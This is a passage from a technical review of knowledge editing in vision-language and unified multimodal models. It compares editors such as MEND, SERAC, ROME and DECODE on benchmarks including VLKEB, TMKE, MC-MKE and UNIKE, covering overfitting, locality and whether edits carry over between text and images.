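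A similar floor probably applies to questions with images. SERAC seems hardly to have applied its edits in this benchmark, since its text scores almost match the unedited model's and it changed less than 1 per cent of answers to unrelated image questions. It scored about 35 per cent on visual entities with either photograph. Measured against that score, fine-tuning the backbone added only about 14 points for each photograph. Edits still carry over to new images after this correction, but the gains are much smaller than the raw scores suggest.

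Portability was poor, especially for semantics and user-specific knowledge. For these, the test placed two pictures side by side and asked, for instance, what colour top the referee signalling offside was wearing. The model had to identify the right gesture and then describe something else in the picture. VLKEB's results are just as weak on a simpler test, in which the model must use a fact about the newly assigned thing. On LLaVA-1.5, MEND's image generality was 99.5 per cent, but its portability was 40.39 per cent, against 40.38 per cent for the unedited model. The edit changed the name the model gave the pictured thing, on both photographs, without improving its answers to questions that depend on that name.

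### When an edit covers too many pictures

Guo and colleagues designed the OKEDIT dataset to measure generality and locality together. For each edit, GPT-4 wrote ten rewordings and listed the objects the picture should contain, and an image generator produced ten new pictures from the list. For the locality test, GPT-4 proposed another answer close to the target, and the image generator made a matching picture.

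One example edit changes the brand of a pictured computer from HP to Lenovo. After the edit, IKE and MEND both gave "lenovo" for another HP computer, as intended, but they also gave it for a Dell computer and a completely black image. GRACE, which applies a stored edit only when the model's internal state is close to the one it saved, applied the edit too narrowly. It gave "lenovo" for the original picture but "hp" for the other HP computer.

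The results for BLIP-2 across the dataset follow the same pattern.

| Editor | Edited input | Rewordings | New images | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 99.5% | 96.8% | 0.4% |
| IKE | 99.4% | 94.2% | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| MEND | 90.8% | 82.8% | 88.3% | 28.9% |
| GRACE | 54.1% | 50.7% | 28.3% | 94.5% |

Fine-tuning scores very well in the first three columns, but it changed nearly every answer it should have left alone. MEND's locality also depends on the test pictures. In Guo and colleagues' runs on BLIP-2, MEND's locality was 69.4 per cent on MMEdit, which draws its locality pictures at random, and 28.9 per cent on OKEDIT, whose locality pictures resemble the edited one.

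The image scores for the other model, MiniGPT-4, are harder to interpret. The unedited model already scores 72.2 per cent on the new images, while GRACE, which leaves almost all unrelated answers unchanged, scores 29.5 per cent. If both were scored against the same target answers, GRACE should have stayed close to the unedited model. OKEDIT's pictures are generated, so they may change details that matter to the question. Guo and colleagues also do not specify whether the model wrote its answers freely.

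*ComprehendEdit* tests each edit on other questions from the same source, rather than on new pictures of the same thing. It selects the questions whose pictures or wording are most and least similar to those of the edited question, then measures how many of the model's earlier mistakes the edit also corrects and how many of its correct answers remain correct. On MMEdit's questions with BLIP-2, every editor scored between 0 and 16 per cent on both measures.

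A low score for repairing other mistakes is not evidence of overfitting, because correcting the name of one bird should not help a model count zebras. Correct answers that become wrong after an edit are more informative, because they show the new answer spreading well beyond the edit's scope. After a SERAC edit to make it identify a bird as a parrot, BLIP-2 also called a gorilla a parrot and answered "par" when asked how many cats were on a couch.

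### Where overfitting to one input is clear

Some editors fail on a new picture or wording even when the test is easy. Most of the clear cases come from fine-tuning the vision side. In VLKEB, Qwen-VL fine-tuned this way gave the new answer for every edited photograph but for only 62.3 per cent of the second photographs of the same things. On mPLUG-Owl2, the score fell from 97.2 to 82.4 per cent. With the backbone fine-tuned instead, Qwen-VL's score fell by only about two points, so the second photographs were not too difficult for the model.

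In a similar case from MMKE-Bench, fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5's projector on visual semantics scored 51.4 per cent on the image used for the edit and 40.7 per cent on another image. If SERAC's scores of 30.0 and 29.2 per cent approximate those of the unedited model, the edit gained about 21 points on the first image and 12 on the second. The drop was smaller for BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. A likely reason for the drop is that these edits change how the model processes the features of one picture, and another picture of the same gesture may have different features.

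Overfitting to wording can be just as severe. In the MMEdit experiments, MiniGPT-4 with its vision side fine-tuned gave the exact new answer to 36.3 per cent of the original questions but only 0.3 per cent of the rewordings. Token accuracy fell only from 72.5 to 60.0 per cent, which hides most of the failure.

Results on real photographs in VLKEB and MMKE-Bench suggest that edits made with MEND, IKE or fine-tuning of the backbone are not generally limited to the photograph used to make them. The edits' specificity is much less certain, because an editor can pass every generality test by making the model give the new answer regardless of the picture. MEND's results on VLKEB are hard to explain that way, but its low locality on OKEDIT suggests that its edits separate the edited thing from others only when the others look different enough.

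## Does an edit made in text work on images, and the reverse?

Edits made with a book's title often fail when the model is given a photograph of the book, and the reverse is also common. Some editing methods appear to work in both directions, but most of these also change the model's answers about other books. A score for cross-modal transfer therefore means little without scores for stability and locality.

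### From a title to a photograph

Fang and colleagues designed a benchmark, TMKE, for edits made in text and tested on images. They took facts from MQuAKE, a text-only editing benchmark, and chose five pictures of each subject from a Google search. For each edit, they drew two of the five pictures at random and replaced the subject's name in the question with a description such as "the book in the image". TMKE has 3,676 examples, 1,324 of them for testing. They left out the opposite direction, from image to text, which they considered impractical because pictures paired with facts are much scarcer than text.

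The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5 after edits made in text. The first column of scores comes from text questions and the other three from questions about photographs.

| Editor | New answer, text question | New answer, photograph | Image locality | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 99.3% | 38.6% | 30.7% |
| IKE | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 20.2% |
| MEND | 98.6% | 67.9% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
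| ROME | 97.8% | 30.6% | 88.5% | 57.9% |
| SERAC | 90.0% | 26.1% | 10.7% | 14.4% |

ROME's failure is the easiest to explain, because it takes its key from the book's title, and a question about "the book in the image" doesn't include the title. ROME did no better on two other models, scoring 27.0 per cent on BLIP-2 and 29.8 per cent on MiniGPT-4, according to *Supplementary Material for Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

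SERAC fails differently. Its image locality of 10.7 per cent suggests that the scope classifier sent most picture questions to the counterfactual model, whether or not they concerned the edit. That model was trained only on text and usually didn't give the new answer. On BLIP-2, SERAC gave the new answer for 78.0 per cent of photographs, but its image locality was only 2.9 per cent, so the higher score doesn't show that it could identify the photographs the edit applied to.

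Fine-tuning lost very little between text and images. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of the backbone, where the model has almost finished computing its answer. A change there can make "William Gibson" more probable for any question about an author, even if the model never connects the photograph with the title.

### Why transfer needs a second score

The stability column supports this explanation. After fine-tuning, the model correctly answered the same question about a photograph of a different subject only 30.7 per cent of the time. Even ROME, which changed few answers about photographs, scored only 57.9 per cent. Fang and colleagues observe that edited models frequently confuse the new subject with the edited one. They give no stability score for the unedited model, so it may have made some of these errors before the edit.

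The two scores together limit the share of edits that can have both given the new answer for the photograph and left the answer about the other thing correct. If the first score is r and the second is s, that share is at most the smaller of r and s, and at least r + s − 1, assuming one test of each kind per edit and scores that count whole answers. The share is between 30.0 and 30.7 per cent for fine-tuning, 20.2 per cent for IKE, and between 14.0 and 46.1 per cent for MEND. For ROME it could be as high as 30.6 per cent, so fine-tuning may have produced no more edits that did both than ROME did, even though fine-tuning's transfer score was three times as high.

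Stability is even lower when the edit uses a photograph. Fine-tuning then scores 6.5 per cent, MEND 14.4 per cent and SERAC 0.7 per cent. Only IKE stays about the same, at 22.1 per cent, because it adds the new fact to the prompt as text in both cases. An image edit ties the new answer to the form of the question more strongly than a text edit does, perhaps because the test question then has the same form as the question used to make the edit.

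Fang and colleagues also compared the photograph used in the edit with the second, unseen one. When they reworded the question, MEND scored 95.4 per cent on the seen photograph and 90.2 per cent on the unseen one, and SERAC fell from 49.8 to 34.9 per cent. They conclude that the model ties particular images to particular answers. With the original wording, however, MEND scored 97.8 per cent on the seen photograph and 98.3 per cent on the unseen one. Its score dropped only when both the photograph and the wording were new, so the model seems to rely on whichever of the two is unchanged from the edit. After text edits, which used neither photograph, scores on the two were almost identical.

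### What neuron overlaps suggest about shortcuts

To find out why edits carry over or fail, Fang and colleagues looked for the neurons behind each answer. They scaled a neuron's activation w from zero to its normal value in m = 10 steps and added up how strongly each step affected the probability P of the answer:

Attr(w) = (w/m) Σₖ ∂P(kw/m)/∂w

They kept every neuron that scored above 0.15. For each fact they did this with three questions. The full question, "Who is the author of the book in the image?", gives the set N_IO. "What is the book in the image?" gives N_IS, and the text question "Who is the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman*?" gives N_SO. From these sets they defined three overlaps:

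M1 = |N_SO ∩ N_IO| / |N_IO|

M2 = |N_I′O′ ∩ N_IO| / |N_IO|

M3 = |N_IS ∩ N_IO| / |N_IS|

M1 is the share of neurons behind the photograph question that also support the text question. M2 compares the edited photograph question with the same question about a different thing, which the primes mark. M3 is the share of neurons for identifying the book that the model also uses to name the author.

M1 tracks ROME's success closely. Where M1 was at least 0.15, ROME's text edits gave the new answer for 75.7 per cent of photographs, and where it was at most 0.05, for only 1.5 per cent. Shared neurons may carry an edit from text to image, but the cause could also run the other way, because M1 depends on what the editor did. In the second group it averaged 0.04 after ROME's edits and 0.21 after fine-tuning. When an edit fails on the photograph, the two questions have different answers, and different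 neurons would naturally support them.

The edits that carried over best tended to be those that spread too far. When the model repeated the edited answer for a different thing, M2 was 0.65, and ROME's edits reached the photograph of the right thing in 78.8 per cent of cases. When the model answered correctly for the different thing, M2 was 0.47, and ROME's edits reached the photograph in 35.1 per cent of cases. With fine-tuning, M2 was 0.64 after text edits and 0.84 after image edits, which fits the lower stability of image edits.

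Fang and colleagues use M3 to argue that fine-tuning creates a shortcut from the words of the question to the new answer, bypassing the picture. In the group with high M1, M3 was 0.03 after fine-tuning and 0.06 after ROME. In the other group, it was 0.022 and 0.028. These differences are small, and without a value for the unedited model it's hard to say that fine-tuning reduced the use of the picture. Tests of behaviour give better support. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was edited to say a boy's shoes are black and still answers "Black" when the shoes in the picture are yellow or when there is no picture.

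### From a photograph to a title

Fu and colleagues tested the direction TMKE leaves out. They adapted MMKE-Bench so that each edited fact has one text-only question that names its subject and one that shows a photograph and refers to "the person in the photo" or similar. The models wrote their answers freely, so teacher forcing did not raise the scores. The table gives the share of exact answers for four editors. FiNE edits selected neurons, and DECODE is the editor Fu and colleagues propose.

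| Editor | InstructBLIP, photograph | InstructBLIP, text | LLaVA, photograph | LLaVA, text | Qwen-VL, photograph | Qwen-VL, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 99.6% | 28.1% | 99.6% | 26.6% | 99.8% | 27.8% |
| FiNE | 86.5% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| DECODE | 91.7% | 96.3% | 91.1% | 94.5% | 97.6% | 92.7% |

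SERAC has by far the largest gap, but this is weak evidence of how a multimodal model stores facts, because the failure is in SERAC's own classifier or counterfactual model. FiNE's gap is more informative because FiNE changes the model itself. It loses 18 percentage points on InstructBLIP, 12 on Qwen-VL and only 4 on LLaVA.

Fine-tuning again appears to solve the problem, but it also greatly changes the model's outputs on questions unrelated to the edit. Fu and colleagues measure locality as the cosine similarity between those outputs before and after the edit. For fine-tuning, this was between 20 and 32 per cent on InstructBLIP and LLaVA, and below 7 per cent on Qwen-VL. These figures are not comparable with the locality scores in TMKE.

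A larger experiment covers both directions, though it trains models on many facts together instead of making single edits. In *MMKU-Bench*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on over 13,000 changed facts. When trained and tested with images, the model gave the new answer 38.4 per cent of the time. It did so 32.2 per cent of the time when trained on text and tested with images, and 19.9 per cent when trained on images and tested in text. InternVL2.5-8B showed the same order, with 35.2, 27.6 and 19.8 per cent. Knowledge seems to pass more easily from text to images than from images to text, but without a score for training and testing in text, we can't tell how much of the drop from images to text comes from the text questions themselves.

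After training on images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the outdated answer to only 7.3 per cent of the text questions. It should have given many more outdated answers if the training had left the text pathway untouched. But the training also damaged the model generally, cutting its score on MME, a broad test of multimodal ability, from 1,692 to 394, so much of the loss of old answers may be forgetting rather than transfer from images to text.

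### How DECODE finds and edits neurons

Fu and colleagues explain the gap between photograph and text by arguing that the model stores a fact in separate places for each kind of input. To find these places they give every feed-forward neuron a contribution score for the answer token t:

s(i, t) = aᵢ (vᵢ · uₜ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i at the last token of the input, vᵢ is the row of the value matrix V that the neuron adds to the hidden state, and uₜ is the vector the model uses to score token t when choosing the next word. A neuron gets a high score if it is strongly active and the vector it adds points towards the answer.

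The researchers ranked all the neurons in the backbone by this score, once for the text question and once for the photograph question, and compared the tops of the two lists. In InstructBLIP, the overlap was 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000. The overlap for the top 1,000 is very small but above chance, since two random sets of that size from the backbone's roughly 350,000 neurons would overlap by about 0.003. When a question contained both the photograph and the name, its top neurons overlapped by about 0.93 with those for the photograph alone. In Qwen-VL, the overlap between text and photograph was around 0.3.

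DECODE edits the two sets in turn, which Fu and colleagues call two-stream editing. It selects the top 20 neurons for each kind of question in InstructBLIP, or 40 in LLaVA and Qwen-VL, and adds a trainable offset to each neuron's row vᵢ. It trains the offsets of one set on the question with the photograph and those of the other on the text question, each time minimising

L = −log P′(o\* | x) + λ KL(P′(· | x) ‖ P(· | x))

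where x is the question, o\* is the new answer, and P and P′ are the model's output probabilities before and after the edit. The first term makes the new answer more probable. The second penalises large changes in the output, but the formula computes it on the edited question itself, so it doesn't directly protect the answers to other questions.

On InstructBLIP, DECODE raised the text score from FiNE's 68.3 per cent to 96.3 per cent. Its locality was only 46 per cent on text questions and 45 per cent on image questions, compared with 40 and 49 per cent for FiNE. DECODE's locality was higher on LLaVA (54 and 56 per cent) and Qwen-VL (69 and 94 per cent). Editing more neurons involves a similar trade-off. In a test on InstructBLIP, editing 40 neurons per set instead of 10 raised the score on photographs from 65 to 99 per cent but lowered text locality from 56 to 37 per cent.

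### Where to edit: the three formats of MC-MKE

Zhang and colleagues test transfer in both directions and add a case that a model fails if it only repeats the edited answer. Their benchmark, MC-MKE, has 2,884 test edits in three formats, for the visual fact (i, e), the textual fact (s, r, o) and the combination (i, r, o). They kept only facts for which the models, before editing, could recognise the picture and answer both the text question and the combined question, so a failure after the edit can't be due to a picture that the model never recognised.

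They measure modality consistency by checking whether the answer in another form changes to match the edit. After a textual edit, the model should give the new author when shown the photograph. After a combined edit, it should give the new author when a question names the book. These text questions come with a black image, so they aren't quite text alone. After a visual edit, the correct answer is different from the one in the edit. For example, if a photograph is relabelled as *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the model should name Harper Lee as the author.

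Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned either the projector (including the Q-Former in InstructBLIP) or the last layer of the backbone. The table gives the consistency scores.

| Edit format | InstructBLIP, projector | InstructBLIP, backbone | MiniGPT-v2, projector | MiniGPT-v2, backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual (i, e) | 38.1% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 8.7% |
| Textual (s, r, o) | 87.6% | 90.4% | 31.7% | 91.2% |
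| Combined (i, r, o) | 76.4% | 86.5% | 24.1% | 84.3% |

Fine-tuning the backbone appears to work very well for textual and combined edits, where the correct answer in the consistency test is the same as in the edit. It almost completely fails the test for visual edits, even though over 95 per cent of them succeeded on the edited input. Its locality was below 5 per cent in every format. The simplest explanation is that the backbone learned to produce the edited words in response to most questions, which counts as transfer whenever those words are correct. Zhang and colleagues warn that high consistency with low locality may come from overfitting.

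They suggest editing the component that matches the knowledge, the projector for visual facts and the backbone for textual ones. MEND's results on InstructBLIP give this some support. Its consistency for visual edits was 18.4 per cent in the projector and 9.5 per cent in the backbone, while for textual edits it was 3.9 per cent in the projector and 55.9 per cent in the backbone. The 55.9 per cent came with a locality of 79 per cent, so it is better evidence of real transfer than fine-tuning's 90.4 per cent. The case for the projector is weaker. Fine-tuning it on InstructBLIP for visual edits left only 0.3 per cent of unrelated answers correct. On MiniGPT-v2, MEND's projector edits reached 11.4 per cent consistency although only 7.6 per cent of them had worked, so a score of around 10 per cent may not come from the edit.

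On MC-MKE, SERAC seems to combine transfer with precision, with 90.4 per cent consistency and 89.5 per cent locality for textual edits on InstructBLIP. Its counterfactual model in this benchmark is the backbone fine-tuned on the edit, and SERAC's consistency score matches that of fine-tuning to the decimal. Locality is high because the classifier keeps unrelated questions away from that model. But the locality questions differ from the edit in both relation and subject. MC-MKE has no questions that change only the subject, such as who wrote a different book, and SERAC did very badly on that kind of question in TMKE.

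Newer models have similar trouble with visual edits. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 the correct names of things they had misidentified, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. The edits succeeded 84 to 100 per cent of the time. But when the models were shown the same photograph and asked a factual question, such as where people commonly play this instrument at weddings, they answered only 8 to 28 per cent correctly. In a sample from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, editing corrected 23 answers, made 29 worse and left 396 unchanged. Part of the problem is that the models often lack the facts. Across the whole benchmark, the same model answered only 32.4 per cent of such questions correctly even when the question included the name, so a better edit could not have corrected most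 of the answers.

### How separate are the pathways?

Fu and colleagues conclude that multimodal models keep knowledge in modality-specific pathways rather than in one representation of each thing. Evidence from unedited models also suggests that different components process pictures and names, but editing results don't support so strict a separation.

Their contribution score measures only what a neuron adds directly to the answer at the last token. It misses neurons that identify the book earlier in the input or act through later layers, and the model may not need a neuron that scores high. When InstructBLIP is shown a photograph of a rabbit and asked which country the breed comes from, the top neuron mainly promotes words such as "golf" and "hole". A causal test would switch off the selected neurons and compare the effect with switching off the same number of random ones, as *Do LLMs and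 VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) does for multi-step reasoning.

The neuron overlap also doesn't predict how well edits carry over. Fu and colleagues describe the overlap in LLaVA as remarkably low, yet FiNE lost only 4 points between photograph and text on that model. It lost 12 points on Qwen-VL, where the overlap was about 0.3. If separate neurons were the main obstacle, Qwen-VL should have had the smaller loss.

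The strongest evidence against strict separation comes from DECODE's own intermediate results. When Fu and colleagues edited only the neurons selected for the photograph in InstructBLIP, the model gave the new answer to 86.7 per cent of the text questions. Editing the text neurons as well raised this to 96.3 per cent. The 86.7 per cent figure needs some caution, because the scores at this stage are almost identical to those in another row of the results, for editing the text neurons first and the photograph neurons second. In LLaVA, editing only the photograph neurons gave 63.9 per cent on text, nearly as much as the 65.9 per cent from editing only the text neurons. Editing only the text neurons gave just 25.8 per cent on photographs.

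These results may mean that the photograph neurons belong to a pathway that the text question also uses, or that the edit made the new answer more likely for many questions, including the text one. The second explanation is a serious possibility because locality at this stage was only about 46 per cent in InstructBLIP and 47 to 51 per cent in LLaVA. Asking the same question about a different person or plant, once by name and once with a photograph, would help distinguish the two explanations, but DECODE's evaluation does not include this stability test.

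## Does a fact edited in text show up in the images a model generates?

A fact edited in text usually doesn't show up in the images a model generates. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine combinations of model and editor. The edits changed the text answer for 58 to 78 per cent of facts, but the new fact appeared in only 7 to 19 per cent of the images. Some of this loss is due to overfitting to wording, which also affects text answers, and some is because the models are poor at drawing unusual things.

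### How a unified model turns text into an image

A unified multimodal model can both answer questions and generate images. In the three that Gao and colleagues tested (Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2), a language model processes the prompt and a second network, the diffusion transformer, generates the image. The diffusion transformer starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until an image remains. The image depends on conditioning vectors, which come from the language model's hidden states for the prompt.

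A text edit changes weights in the language model, so it can affect the picture only through these vectors. Suppose an edit is meant to change the colour the model gives for apples from red to blue. The language model only has to rank "blue" above "red" after "The colour of the apple is" to get the text answer right. But for the picture to show a blue apple, the edit has to change the vectors for a prompt such as "a photo of an apple", which doesn't mention colour, in a way that makes the diffusion transformer draw the apple blue.

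### Earlier edits to image generators

Older image generators such as Stable Diffusion use a separate text encoder, and the first editing methods changed either this encoder or the cross-attention layers that connect it to the image network. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME, which changes the cross-attention layers so that "a pack of roses" has much the same effect as "a pack of blue roses". It succeeded on 88.1 per cent of images for the edited prompts and 69.0 per cent for related ones, and left 68.3 per cent of images for unrelated prompts unaffected. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) applied a ROME-style update to the text encoder and reported success rates of 93.4 per cent on edited prompts and 86.8 per cent on related ones for its own dataset, RoAD. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image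 Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffQuickFix, which changes the encoder's first self-attention layer. After an edit to who the US president is, the CLIP similarity between the images and the new fact rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

The scores for TIME and ReFACT are generous because an image passed if CLIP rated it closer to the new description than to the old one. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing*, required an image to match the new description nearly as well as images an unedited model generated from that description. Under this rule, ReFACT scored only 39.1 per cent on RoAD's edited prompts. A later editor, EMCID, scored 82.6 per cent on the edited prompts in Gu and colleagues' own dataset. Its score fell to 48.5 per cent when the prompt put the same words in a new scene, and by a smaller amount,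 to 39.4 per cent, when the prompt also reworded them, for example from "the president of the United States" to "the leader of the United States".

### The UNIKE benchmark

Unified models replace the separate encoder with a full language model, so researchers can directly apply editors designed for text-only models. Gao and colleagues built the UNIKE benchmark to test whether such edits affect the images a model generates, whereas TMKE tests text answers about photographs. (UniKE, an editor that Pan and colleagues proposed in 2024, is unrelated.) Of the benchmark's 2,971 edit subjects, 964 have a visible attribute changed (colour, material, shape, size or pattern) and 2,007 have a relation changed, such as a person's occupation or a building's location.

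The image prompts mention neither the old value nor the new one, because a model asked for "a blue apple" might draw one without any edit. Gao and colleagues call such prompts answer-neutral. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then checks the image. In the apple example, it receives the image, a question about the apple's colour and the requirement that the apple be blue, and classifies the image as meeting that requirement or not.

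Attribute edits have up to four stages, each with its own text prompt and image prompt:

1. The apple appears alone.
2. It appears in a realistic setting.
3. It appears among several interacting things.
4. The prompt asks for something derived from it, such as apple sauce.

With the relation edits, this gives 5,535 tests. The last stage is a debatable test of editing. Red apples don't make red sauce, so it isn't clear that blue apples should make blue sauce.

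The three editors, MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, change feed-forward weights in several of the language model's layers. AlphaEdit is also designed to confine the change to directions that should have little effect on the model's existing knowledge. Gao and colleagues applied the edits one after another to the same model, and counted a text answer as correct if its first token was right. The table gives the results for PMET. The last two columns show results when the model wrote a short rationale before generating an image.

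| Model | New fact in text answer | New fact in image | New fact in rationale | New fact in image after rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2% | 9.7% | 53.6% | 28.3% |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3% | 18.5% | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2% | 11.4% | 52.0% | 16.0% |

AlphaEdit's relation edits on OmniGen2 had the highest text score in the study, about 92 per cent, but only 13 per cent of those edits appeared in images. The best image score, 18.5 per cent, came from a different set of edits, so the two top scores are not directly comparable.

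### Losing the fact in text, and losing it in the drawing

Much of the loss occurs before the model generates an image. Between the first and second stages, text success on attribute edits fell by roughly 70 per cent on average, although the prompt still named both the thing and the attribute. In one second-stage prompt, for example, the model has to describe the pattern on the feathers of "the peacock in its natural habitat". Adding more things to the scene in the third stage made little further difference, so the loss comes mainly from departing from the edited sentence, not from the complexity of the scene. The attribute scores behind the table seem to come from the first stage alone, which is the easiest, because they are too high to be averages over all four stages.

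An answer-neutral image prompt is even further from the edited sentence because it doesn't mention the attribute. If the model still draws a red apple, the edit may have failed to carry over to the new wording, and a text description of the scene might have shown the same failure. Comparing text answers to the edited sentence with images from a different prompt therefore mixes overfitting to the wording with overfitting to text output.

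The rationales help to separate them. Gao and colleagues prompted the model to recall what it knew about the subject and describe how it should look. For attribute edits, the share of rationales containing the new fact fell by only about a tenth from the first stage to the second, and by a quarter by the fourth. The first drop may not be a real loss, because Gao and colleagues divided by the number of first-stage tests, and the second stage has 9 per cent fewer tests. Many edits that seem to vanish when the wording changes can therefore still be recovered with a suitable prompt.

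The other loss occurs between stating the fact and drawing it. The new fact appeared in about half as many images as rationales on Ovis-U1, and in about a third as many on the other two models. Image accuracy was 35 to 40 per cent lower in the later stages than in the first.

Fine-tuning produces a similar split between text and images. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, trained three unified models on about 100 facts, some of them deliberately false, such as calling a microwave oven a rice cooker. For the false facts, training a model to answer questions about pictures greatly improved its answers but barely changed its drawings, while training it to draw mainly improved its drawings.

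Facts learned from images can partly carry over to text. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) describes models that learned new facts only from training images and could then give some of them in text. But in *Modal Aphasia* (2025), a model made over seven times as many factual errors when describing well-known images, such as film posters, as when drawing them from memory.

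### How much of the edit reaches the image generator

To find out why edits fail to change the picture, Gao and colleagues measured how far 100 PMET edits moved the conditioning vectors. The table shows one minus the cosine similarity between the edited and unedited models' vectors, so 0 means that the edit left a vector's direction unchanged. The first column averages the change over individual tokens, while the other two compare the average vectors that the diffusion transformer receives. Figures in the first column are therefore not directly comparable with those in the other two.

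| Model | Language model's output | Input to diffusion transformer | Same, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.154 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 0.139 | 0.031 | 0.064 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.038 | 0.018 | 0.092 |

The models pass on their hidden states differently. OmniGen2 sends the final hidden states of all text tokens directly to the diffusion transformer. BLIP3o-4B adds 64 learned query tokens to the prompt and sends only the hidden states of those query tokens. Ovis-U1 joins the hidden states of the last two layers into a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, then reduces it to 1,536 numbers with a fixed matrix W.

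This matrix, the frozen projection W, discards part of every edit. If the edit changes a token's vector by δ, the diffusion transformer receives only Wδ. W preserves at most 1,536 independent directions, and any part of δ outside them is lost. A random change would keep 1,536/4,096, or 37.5 per cent, of its squared length on average. The three editors' changes kept 32 to 35 per cent, so they are no better matched to the projection than random changes. The editors don't alter W, so it can't adapt to pass more of the edit.

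It's less clear that the projection explains Ovis-U1's low image score. The edit was already weak before the projection, changing the vectors by only 7.8 per cent of their original size, compared with 52.7 per cent in BLIP3o-4B and 26.2 per cent in OmniGen2. In a separate measurement after the projection, the change was 7.7 per cent. If the two measurements are comparable, the projection shrinks the edit and the rest of the signal by about the same proportion.

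The size of the change also doesn't reliably predict whether the image will show the new fact. In BLIP3o-4B, edits changed the language model's output far more than in the other models, yet over 80 per cent of its images still lacked the new fact. Gao and colleagues suggest that the change must also point in a direction that the diffusion transformer can use. Inside Ovis-U1's diffusion transformer, the change stayed almost the same size from block to block, which they take as evidence that the loss occurs earlier. But a change can keep its size through every block and still not visibly affect the image.

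### Why stating the fact first helps

Gao and colleagues call their remedy Reasoning-augmented Parameter Editing. The edited model writes its rationale, and the image generator receives it along with the original prompt. If the rationale describes the apple as blue, the generator can use the word "blue" as it would in any other description, instead of depending on a small change in the vectors for "apple".

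This raised overall image accuracy for all nine combinations of model and editor. The largest gain was 18.6 percentage points, for PMET on Ovis-U1. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found the same with invented character profiles. They used fine-tuning to add the profiles to the language side of several models, but most of the models could not use them when generating images until they first reasoned in text.

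With PMET, adding a rationale raised BLIP3o-4B's score by less than one point and slightly lowered its score on relation edits. The model uses 64 query tokens whether the text is a long rationale or a short prompt, which may limit the benefit. Niu and colleagues report that models with such queries retrieve some new knowledge without written reasoning, which would fit BLIP3o-4B's higher score without a rationale.

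The larger changes in the conditioning vectors are weaker evidence for this explanation, because any added text changes them, whether or not it contains the edited fact. Gao and colleagues did not compare the edited model's rationales with an unedited model's.

Having the model write the fact down also doesn't fix the underlying problem, because without that step the edited model still usually draws the apple in its old colour. The step is also unreliable. Nearly half of PMET's rationales omit the new fact, and many of the images fail even when the rationale includes it.

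### Drawing skill and the automated judge

A model may fail to draw a blue apple because the edit didn't reach the image generator, or because it draws apples red regardless of the prompt. UNIKE doesn't include the simplest control, which would be to ask the unedited model for "a blue apple", but its rationales allow a rough estimate of how much each cause contributes. On Ovis-U1 with PMET, the image score was 53 per cent of the rationale score. If the model successfully drew the facts it gave in text at that rate, its image accuracy would be about 38 per cent. Limited drawing skill and strict judging would then account for 34 points of the 62-point gap between text and images, and the edit's failure to reach the image generator for the other 28. By the same calculation, drawing and judging account for over 80 per cent of the gap on the other two models. This assumes that images succeed only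 when the rationale contains the fact, and that the image generator receives the rationale intact, which is doubtful for BLIP3o-4B.

Other tests also suggest that difficulty with drawing is a large part of the problem. Wang and colleagues found that unedited OmniGen2 answered 86 per cent of questions about real-world knowledge correctly in text but only 36 per cent in images. For Ovis-U1, the figures were 87 and 43 per cent. False facts are even harder to draw. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) asked image generators, including OmniGen2, for scenes that break natural laws. All of them did worse than on ordinary scenes, even when the prompt described the result. SANA 1.5's score, for example, fell from 0.82 to 0.35.

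Results also vary with how easy a fact is to show in an image. In UNIKE, occupation was the easiest relation, since a uniform or a tool is enough to show it, while creator was among the hardest. If an edit changes the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* to William Gibson, a picture of the book can show this only if the model writes his name legibly on the cover.

The judge adds further uncertainty. Gao and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings, and they show the judge the expected answer, which could bias it towards agreeing. Niu and colleagues avoid this by having a model first describe the image, then compare the description with the answer without seeing the image. Wang and colleagues' judge, a different model on a different task, agreed with people on 92 per cent of 200 samples. An 8 per cent error rate could not produce a 60-point gap, but it would matter a great deal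 for image scores of around 10 per cent. Some images may also pass by chance, and without a score for the unedited model, we can't tell how many successes are due to the edit.

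## What has the model learned when an edit only seems to work?

An edited model can give the new answer for the edited photograph, a second photograph and a reworded question even though the edit changed the wrong thing. Two sets of experiments on models that answer questions about pictures suggest what these models learn instead. Wu and colleagues argue that the model still recognises the old thing in the picture but has learned to call it by the new name, while Han and colleagues argue that it has learned to give the new answer to questions like the edited one, whatever the picture shows.

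### Entity Identity Confusion

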